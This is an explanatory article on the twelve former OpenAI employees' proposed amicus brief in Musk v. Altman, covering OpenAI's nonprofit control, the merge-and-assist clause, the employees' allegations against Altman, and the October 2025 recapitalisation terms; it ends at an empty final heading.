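# The former OpenAI employees' amicus brief in Musk v. Altman (April 2025)

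## What was the lawsuit about, and what did OpenAI plan to change?

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and a co-founder of OpenAI, brought in 2024 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk alleged that OpenAI had taken his money as a charity and then turned itself into a business. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked the federal court in California for permission to file an amicus brief supporting Musk, as NBC San Diego reported in *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. An amicus brief is a submission offered to help the court by someone who is not a party to the case. People who file one are called amici, from the Latin for "friends of the court". They need the court's permission, known as leave to file, and the judge does not consider the brief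 without it.

On 1 May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the former employees permission to file, so the document remained a proposed brief. The lawsuit continued until May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026).

The twelve former employees objected to OpenAI's planned restructuring because it would end the nonprofit's control of the company.

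### From charity to capped-profit company

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit research lab. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders declared in the incorporation papers that the organisation was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its technology would benefit the public.

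Such declarations have legal force. Rose Chan Loui, a scholar of nonprofit law, explains that a charity's stated purpose binds the assets it has already devoted to that purpose. To change it, the charity must go to court, with the state attorney general taking part, and show that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful.

Donations funded the lab for a few years. In a blog post about its history, OpenAI (2024) counted $137 million in cash gifts, less than a third of it from Musk. But the most capable AI systems turned out to need enormous computing power, and by 2019 the organisation estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, more than anyone was going to donate.

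In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board governed the business, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial interest. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

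### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to replace this arrangement. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

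Musk called this a conversion of the nonprofit into a for-profit. OpenAI (2025) rejected that word in an April 2025 court filing because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be richer than before. That is true, but the nonprofit stood to lose control, meaning its board's power to govern the business, which is different from owning shares in it.

| | Capped-profit structure, from 2019 | December 2024 plan |
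|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The nonprofit's own board governs the business | OpenAI had not disclosed who would sit on the PBC's board or how they would get there |
| Whom do directors owe duties to? | The nonprofit's charitable mission, ahead of investors | The PBC and its shareholders, with a duty to balance their interests against a public benefit |
| Who receives the profits? | Investors and employees up to their caps, then the nonprofit | Shareholders, the nonprofit among them; OpenAI had not said whether any caps would remain |

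The blank in the first row reflects a gap in what was known. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to find out who would be on the new board. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors of a Delaware corporation, and Chan Loui read the plan as leaving the nonprofit with a minority stake. If so, the nonprofit would have had a vote, but probably not the deciding one.

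The second row also leaves out a difference in who can go to court. Under the 2019 structure, the two attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the charitable purpose on the public's behalf. In a PBC, according to *Not for Private Gain*, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they have an obvious reason to favor profit. The letter is advocacy, and its signatories include Lessig and five of the twelve former employees. But Chan Loui similarly says that a typical Delaware PBC answers only to its own board on whether it is serving the public good.

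### Why OpenAI said it needed the change

OpenAI's argument was mainly about money. Training GPT-4 (2023) had taken 67 times as much computing power as GPT-3 and nearly 1.2 million times as much as GPT-1 (2018). Google, Amazon, Meta and Musk's own company xAI were spending billions to compete for the same chips and researchers, and all of them could offer ordinary shares. OpenAI told the court that it was at a disadvantage because its capped profit interests were less familiar to investors and recruits. It had also complained in the December announcement that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

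Investors had by then attached conditions to their money. Axios reported in *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) that investors in the October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete the change within two years. On 31 March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would invest $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December if OpenAI restructured by the end of 2025 or, in some circumstances, early 2026. If OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank would invest only $10 billion more after April, so the delay could cost OpenAI $20 billion.

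SoftBank's condition was that OpenAI carry out a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", that is, a change to the rules by which profits flow to investors, employees and the nonprofit. The published terms contain no demand that the nonprofit give up control, which weakens OpenAI's case for the December plan. An investor's demand for ordinary shares without a cap is a reason to change the third row of the table, but not necessarily the first two. *Not for Private Gain* raised this objection at the time, noting that OpenAI had never explained how nonprofit control and the profit caps were connected.

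Later events support the objection. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a revised plan under which the nonprofit would keep control (OpenAI, 2025). SoftBank paid in full anyway, as it confirmed in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

OpenAI's plan also faced a legal difficulty. If OpenAI could not raise enough money under nonprofit control, it might argue that its original purpose had become impracticable. Chan Loui doubts that this would work, because the purpose in its incorporation papers is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which an organisation can pursue without being the first to build AGI. OpenAI appeared to claim that it was changing its activities but not its purpose. She finds that plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but less plausible for one whose main activity was overseeing how a particular company developed AGI.

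### Musk's money and his exit

Musk's time at OpenAI was short, and sources differ on how much he donated. The judge's March 2025 order gives "$44+ million", a figure neither side disputed, while OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million. Both are far below the $1 billion OpenAI says he had pledged.

Musk fell out with OpenAI's other founders in 2017, when they all agreed that the lab needed a for-profit arm. According to OpenAI, he wanted to be its chief executive, own most of its equity and control its board. The others refused, and Sutskever wrote to him that the aim was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, failed to persuade them, and left the board in February 2018. OpenAI's lawyers wrote this account to discredit him, but they quote his emails at length. In March 2023 he founded xAI, a direct competitor,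 so by the time he sued, he stood to gain commercially from anything that slowed OpenAI down.

Musk sued twice. He filed the first suit in a California state court on 29 February 2024, alleging breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*). Its central claim relied on a "Founding Agreement" that Musk pieced together from the incorporation certificate, an email exchange with Altman and a blog post. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and Musk withdrew it without explanation on 11 June, the day before the hearing on that request.

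Musk filed the second suit in federal court on 5 August 2024. In his *Complaint*, Musk (2024) called the affair "a textbook tale of altruism versus greed" and brought fifteen counts, including fraud, racketeering, breach of contract and false advertising. In November he expanded the suit to twenty-six claims, adding xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, as a defendant. Breach of charitable trust became central to the case, though it was not among the original fifteen counts. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets only for the charitable purpose for which they were given. If Musk's gifts had created one, OpenAI could not simply move the assets into an ordinary business.

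### The "toss-up" ruling

Two weeks after expanding the suit, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a party from acting while the case is being decided. Among other things, he wanted the judge to forbid any step towards converting OpenAI into a for-profit enterprise. Courts rarely grant such orders. The plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

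At the hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and expressed surprise that anyone would give so much money "on a handshake", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*. Six days later, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, and the judge later said the bid undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

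The judge denied the injunction on 4 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) is more favourable to Musk on the charitable trust than the outcome suggests. The evidence for a trust was emails and some later social media posts, with no contract or gift document. In 2015 Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied "Agree on all". In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding what might become a start-up, and Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI, however, had evidence that Musk had himself considered turning the lab into a for-profit. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient, and called Musk's likelihood of success "a toss-up".

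The judge denied the motion because Musk had to show that he was likely to succeed, and she considered the question a toss-up. But she largely agreed with him on the rest of the test, provided that a trust existed. In that case, preventing a breach would serve the public, the balance of equities would favor him, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would do "significant and irreparable harm". She offered to hold an early trial on this claim in the autumn of 2025. By April the date had moved to the spring of 2026, according to *OpenAI's Countersuit of Elon Musk Alleges Harassment and 'Sham' Takeover Bid* (Johnivan, 2025).

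Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School read the ruling to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that the court needed more evidence (NBC Bay Area, *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*, 2025). That reading seems fair, though the order did not find that OpenAI had made a binding promise to anyone.

### Where the case stood when the twelve came forward

OpenAI countersued Musk on 9 April 2025, accusing him of a campaign of harassment that included a "sham bid" for its assets. It asked the court to restrain him and hold him liable for the damage. Two days later, the former employees asked to file their amicus brief.

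By then the judge had ruled on the preliminary injunction, and the parties were fighting over a motion to dismiss, which is a defendant's request to end claims early. On a preliminary injunction, the judge weighs evidence and estimates who will probably win, which is why the 2015 and 2017 emails mattered. On a motion to dismiss, she assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a claim the law can remedy, so new evidence from outside the complaint matters very little.

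Gonzalez Rogers had already decided parts of OpenAI's motion in her March order. She dismissed the claims about self-dealing and about directors with ties to both OpenAI and Microsoft, but held that Musk, as a donor, had sufficient standing to sue over the alleged trust. The rest of the motion was still pending, and the twelve former employees offered their brief in support of Musk's opposition to it. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024 and could describe what the company had told its staff about nonprofit control. Such testimony bears on disputed facts, which the judge was not yet being asked to resolve in April 2025.

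## What did the twelve former employees argue?

The twelve argued that OpenAI could keep its safety promises only while the nonprofit controlled the business, and that its leaders had told them so for years. They supported Musk's lawsuit but relied on their own experience as staff rather than on anything OpenAI had promised him. The quotations from their brief come from news reports.

### The signers and their lawyer

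The signers, who worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, were Rosemary Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Jacob Hilton, Todor Markov, Steven Adler, Neil Chowdhury, Richard Ngo, William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Jeffrey Wu and Carroll Wainwright. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that most had titles in AI safety, policy or alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

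Campbell, who later testified at the trial, worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she left at the end of 2024, when OpenAI was dissolving the team. OpenAI had hired Kokotajlo to forecast the future of AI. Krueger was a policy researcher, and Hilton and Markov were researchers.

Lessig began working with former OpenAI staff in 2024, when he offered Kokotajlo free legal help. Kokotajlo sent others to him, and by June Lessig was representing 15 former employees who wanted to warn the public about the company without risking a lawsuit, Gazetteer SF reported. He had earlier represented Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents. In April 2025 he filed the twelve signers' motion for leave to file the brief.

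### From nonprofit control to broken trust

The former employees' argument starts from OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Pursuing that mission could cost investors money, for example if a model would sell well but was not safe to release. Someone must then have the power and the duty to decide against the investors, and at OpenAI that was the nonprofit's board. The former employees therefore called the structure a "crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). NBC San Diego quoted their argument that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role.

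This claim is stronger than saying the restructuring was unwise. If control is part of the mission, the nonprofit cannot sell it at any price, so OpenAI cannot defend the restructuring by pointing out that the nonprofit would end up richer.

The former employees had heard much of this from OpenAI's own leaders. They recalled an all-staff meeting around the end of 2020 at which Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to "ensuring that safety and broad societal benefits were prioritised over short-term financial gains", as Firstpost quotes the brief. In May 2023, Altman wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission". He explained that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business, that every director had to further the mission, and that only the nonprofit would govern AGI technologies.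 OpenAI similarly told the public in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the nonprofit "can override any for-profit interests" and could even cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

The remark at the staff meeting depends on the signers' memory, but it is so similar to Altman's public Senate testimony that there is little reason to doubt it. OpenAI would do better to argue that Altman was describing how the company worked in 2023 and never promised the senators that it would always work that way. The former employees could answer that "critical" is more than a description. If the mission is permanent and nonprofit control is critical to it, OpenAI needs a very good reason to give up that control.

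The signers alleged that OpenAI also used nonprofit control to recruit, especially among people who worried about AI safety. Some of these recruits turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because of it, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Researchers could also have worked on safety at Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other OpenAI employees had left in 2020 to found. But Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, while a charity controlled OpenAI's business.

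A 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, discussed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, gives the recruiting claim some independent support. According to the investigation, Altman assured early recruits that OpenAI would stay purely nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to join. Anyone who joined after the structure changed in 2019 could see that it was not fixed, so they had somewhat less reason to rely on it, though the nonprofit had kept control through that change.

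The former employees concluded that giving up control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments. Their position resembled that of Musk, who said he had given money because OpenAI was a charity. They had given years of work, some after passing up other offers. A salaried employee's disappointment does not create a charitable trust, so their experience was useful to Musk mainly as evidence of what OpenAI had told people about itself.

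### The merge-and-assist clause

The clearest example in the brief was a promise in the OpenAI Charter known as the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in the last stages of building AGI. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

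Suppose a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI is well behind. The nonprofit's board has to ask what would be best for humanity. Under the Charter, OpenAI fulfils its mission if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI, so the board could help the rival and still do its job. Investors might lose a great deal, but they had agreed in advance that the Charter came first.

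Ordinary shareholders would have the opposite incentive. Their shares are valuable because OpenAI may one day sell the most capable AI, and helping a rival build it first would destroy much of that value. The former employees, quoted in The Decoder, predicted that shareholders in control would want OpenAI to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". They also warned that a for-profit OpenAI might build powerful AI whose benefits were "concentrated among its shareholders".

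Profit caps alone would not solve this problem. An investor with a capped return could still make a fortune if OpenAI won the race, and might lose most of it if OpenAI stood aside. Such an investor would have less to gain from racing than an ordinary shareholder, but would probably still want OpenAI to race. Under the 2019 structure, however, investors did not get to decide whether it did.

The former employees argued that, after the restructuring, OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to the clause. A commitment is credible if whoever makes it will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. Credibility matters long before anyone is close to AGI, because a rival's managers can spend longer on safety tests if they expect OpenAI to help them, but have a reason to hurry if they expect it to race.

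### How strong is the prediction?

The signers knew firsthand what Altman had told the staff, what had attracted them to OpenAI and which other jobs they had turned down. But the new company did not yet exist, so they could only predict how its directors would behave. They based that prediction on incentives, and an outsider can judge their reasoning about as well as they can.

One weakness is that the directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public as well as shareholders. A board that cared enough about safety could choose to help a rival, although nobody outside the company could easily force it to. OpenAI also did not specify in the clause who would decide whether a rival was "value-aligned" or close enough to AGI, so even a nonprofit board could avoid stopping by finding that no rival qualified.

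More damaging evidence came out a year after the brief. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was at OpenAI when it negotiated Microsoft's 2019 investment, and his top safety demand was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a passage that thezvi quotes. According to the New Yorker, when Amodei confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei then read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman does not remember this.

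If Amodei is right, nonprofit control did not protect the clause from a large investor. But he leads a competitor, and the veto may have mattered less than he thought. OpenAI promised in the Charter to stop competing and start assisting, but the word "merge" appears only in the clause's nickname. A veto over mergers would rule out the fullest kind of help, but OpenAI could presumably still have stopped its own work and shared its research.

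The "stop and assist" commitment has since become less prominent, even though OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. In April 2026 Altman published a new statement of principles that no longer mentions stepping aside for a rival (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). The commitment may still apply, though. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode on the restructuring, treats it as still binding.

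The former employees were probably right that shareholders would want to race, but their case that a nonprofit board would stop was weaker. Such a board would have had a duty to consider stopping, though OpenAI's history gives limited reason to be confident that it would have stopped.

### Markov's declaration

Markov also submitted a three-page declaration, a signed statement of facts, about the agreements OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign. Those employees risked losing equity they had already earned as part of their pay unless they agreed never to criticise the company. They also could not reveal that the agreement existed, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Some had only a week to decide. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million, Gazetteer SF reported.

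After Vox exposed the agreements in May 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also denied knowing about it at a staff meeting, according to Futurism.

Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his denial. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 and the provisions that let OpenAI take back equity. The chief strategy officer and the former head of personnel had also signed such provisions, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. OpenAI apologised, said it was removing the non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers, and released most former employees from them.

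Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", as Goldman quotes him. The signature does not quite prove that Altman lied, because chief executives sign long documents that other people draft, and he may have approved a power to cancel equity without knowing that managers were using it to keep people quiet. But it shows that he could easily have known. Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified in 2026 that the directors also had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice reported.

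Markov then reasoned that if Altman had lied about the agreements, he was very likely lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. Markov wrote that OpenAI had presented the Charter to staff as "the foundational document guiding all of our strategic decisions". He had come to see it as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", that provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth.

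Dishonesty about one subject is only weak evidence of dishonesty about another, but a later disclosure fits Markov's charge. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, meant to keep very advanced AI under human control. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it received between one and two per cent. thezvi quotes Jan Leike, who co-led the team, as saying the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

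### What was left to lose?

Markov's declaration is in some tension with the former employees' warning that the restructuring would remove an essential safeguard. If the Charter had never restrained OpenAI, the restructuring would seem only to make that lack of restraint official.

The best way to reconcile Markov's accusation with the brief is to separate the Charter from nonprofit control. The Charter is a set of promises that executives can ignore unless someone enforces them. Nonprofit control makes enforcement possible, because the board can dismiss the chief executive and an attorney general can go to court if the directors neglect the mission. Markov accused OpenAI's leaders of ignoring the promises, while the brief argued for preserving the power to enforce them. A board that failed to enforce the Charter in 2024 could still enforce it in 2030 if it still controlled the company.

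Markov appears to have seen it this way, since he wrote on X that "the nonprofit needs to retain control of the for-profit". OpenAI's complaint that the structure kept its board from directly considering investors' interests also suggests that control had a practical effect, because the company would otherwise have had little reason to object.

But this reconciliation weakens the brief, because it makes nonprofit control a safeguard that might work in the future rather than one that already worked. The board had used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. It rehired him the same month, and McCauley and another independent director resigned. Markov's charge also complicates the signers' use of Altman's assurances. If Altman did not mean them, they are poor evidence of what OpenAI intended, although an insincere promise can still bind the person who makes it.

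### The signers' interests

OpenAI responded to the filing partly by noting that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Markov was one of them. Anthropic competed with OpenAI and might even have been the kind of "safety-conscious" rival that OpenAI had promised to help. But Markov also had a financial reason to want the lawsuit to fail. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money if Elon's lawsuit is successful". He wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

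At least five of the twelve had no job at Anthropic. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry also signed *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter to the attorneys general. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that the group behind the letter said none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

Several of them had already made up their minds about OpenAI, which is a more likely source of bias. Kokotajlo and Saunders had accused the company of a "reckless" race for dominance, Krueger had called for more accountability and transparency, and Wainwright had said that nobody should trust OpenAI's promises to do the right thing later. The twelve were also volunteers, mostly from safety and policy jobs, rather than a cross-section of the staff. They are good witnesses to what OpenAI told people who cared about safety, but an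 engineer who joined for the salary or the technology might have paid little attention to who controlled the company.

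## How did OpenAI respond, and did the nonprofit keep control?

OpenAI answered the former employees on the day they filed. In a statement printed by Goldman, the company said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It said it was only turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic and xAI already used. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, including Markov's charge of lying.

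The remark about the nonprofit was true, but it didn't address the objection, which was about who would control the company, not whether the nonprofit would survive. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have become a rich charity with no power to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

The comparison with Anthropic is a better argument. If a public benefit corporation was good enough for Anthropic, where Markov had gone to work, it is not obvious why it should be unacceptable at OpenAI. In reply, *Not for Private Gain* accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but argued that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard in its incorporation papers and had "repeatedly benefited from its charitable structure". It argued that OpenAI could not now discard that structure under the pressure the structure was meant to withstand.

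A month later, OpenAI relied on the same distinction. In a letter to California's attorney general, its lawyers warned that AGI might end up with companies "that lack a charitable mission", and they named xAI as one.

### The appeal to the attorneys general

Musk's lawsuit depended partly on whether his donations had created a charitable trust. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not have to prove that his donations had done so, because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

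Five of the twelve therefore also took their case to these officials. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry joined more than 30 signatories of *Not for Private Gain*, which its organisers date to 17 April and published on 23 April. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz also signed.

Like the brief, the letter treated control as something the nonprofit could not sell at any price. The signatories compared OpenAI's plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The analogy slightly overstates OpenAI's importance. There was only one Manhattan Project, but several companies were racing to build AGI in 2025, so control of OpenAI was worth less than it would have been without competitors. Keeping control would still do more for OpenAI's stated purpose than grants for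 health care or education.

The signatories put 13 questions to OpenAI through the attorneys general. They asked, for example, what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the company's safeguards to the Senate, and September 2024. Besides nonprofit control, they wanted the officials to preserve the profit caps, keep AGI itself in the nonprofit's hands, and remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

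In Goldman's report on the letter, OpenAI's reply was close to its answer to the brief, but it added that, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "do not support a nonprofit". This again concerned the nonprofit's money rather than its power.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI said it had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and holding talks with the offices of two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a larger role for the attorneys general, stating that OpenAI changed its plan after their "engagement and prompting".

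No public evidence shows that the former employees' brief caused the change. The reversal came 24 days after they filed, but Jennings had opened her review in October 2024. Bonta's investigation had also begun well before the brief, by his account in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The judge had refused to accept the brief four days before the announcement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control* (2025) lists former employees among the critics who had pressured OpenAI, along with AI experts and Musk. The twelve may well have contributed to that pressure, especially the five who wrote to the officials reviewing the plan, but nobody can separate their share from the rest.

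On 9 April, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), quoting the former employees' brief to defend the 2019 structure. The brief had called that structure a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its mission. The twelve former employees had written those words to stop OpenAI from removing the safeguard. By 15 May, OpenAI had agreed to keep some form of it, so the quotation was not unfair, but OpenAI will find it harder to argue in future that nonprofit control is dispensable.

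Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Altman said the plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". But it would remove the profit caps and give everyone ordinary stock. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

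This is a weak reason to remove the caps. If competition keeps profits modest, investors never reach their caps and lose nothing to them. The caps matter only if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, which is the case they were written for. OpenAI's other complaint, that investors found the caps unfamiliar, is more convincing.

### What can a controlling shareholder do?

OpenAI had said little about what "control" would mean. Five of the people behind *Not for Private Gain* wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, arguing that under Delaware's default rules the nonprofit's control would be much weaker than before.

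Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business directly, and the company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". In a public benefit corporation, the directors manage the business, and a controlling shareholder mostly chooses the directors. No matter who appointed them, the directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and the stated public benefit.

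Suppose the nonprofit wants to delay a lucrative model, but the company's directors decide that, on balance, they should release it. The nonprofit could dismiss them, but their successors would have the same duties and might feel bound to make the same decision. The attorneys general would also be weaker, since they supervise the nonprofit and can only make it use the powers it has. *Not for Private Gain* therefore asked them to have the mission's priority written into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

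OpenAI answered some of its critics' objections in a letter of 15 May. It said that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and that a sale or a change of mission would need the nonprofit's consent. OpenAI's lawyers described the directors' duties as the same three-way balance that the critics had described, but presented it as an advantage because it made the company accountable to investors as well as to the mission. They also pointed to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company behind Firefox.

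The critics' example probably understates the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. A duty to "balance" leaves them a lot of discretion, and a determined nonprofit could choose people who would give the mission great weight. But it could not make them put the mission first, and OpenAI had not yet offered to require that.

OpenAI's lawyers were less fair in accusing the petitioners of "misconceptions" for saying that the nonprofit would lose control. When the coalition wrote its petition in April, OpenAI's announced plan was for the new company to "run and control" the business.

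### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for many commitments. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table below compares the final terms with the December 2024 plan and with what the former employees had wanted to preserve.

| What the former employees wanted | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
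|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps its controlling role | The PBC would run and control the business | The nonprofit appoints all PBC directors and can remove them, but does not manage the business directly |
| Safety comes before investors' returns | Directors would balance the two | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but balance interests on other matters |
| The Charter's commitments survive | OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would adopt them | The PBC adopts the Charter's principles, though its certificate of incorporation does not contain them |
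| Shareholders do not take most of the benefits | OpenAI had not said whether profit caps would remain | No caps; the nonprofit holds 26% and may receive more shares |

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, not from that stake. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes these shares, called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, only it can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or issue other shares that carry a vote on directors.

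Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that other shareholders can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This is currently a small threat to the Foundation's control. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it, which is impossible without Microsoft. The threat will grow if OpenAI dilutes the Foundation's stake by issuing new shares.

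The safety terms came closest to meeting the objections critics raised in May. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the certificate of incorporation, where the critics had wanted it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a company director.

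The published terms do not say precisely what counts as a safety and security issue. Lobbying against regulation probably does not, but the promise to stop competing with a safer rival is less clear. The directors must ignore what shareholders would lose if they treat that decision as a matter of safety, but must weigh the loss if they treat it as business strategy. OpenAI originally made the promise for the sake of safety, which favours treating it as a safety issue. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", but the critics think the promise would bind the company fully only if it were in the certificate.

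The attorneys general also secured ways to monitor OpenAI. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The critics thought these terms might lead to closer supervision in practice than the old structure, under which the officials had broad powers but received no regular reports.

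### Who got the money above the caps?

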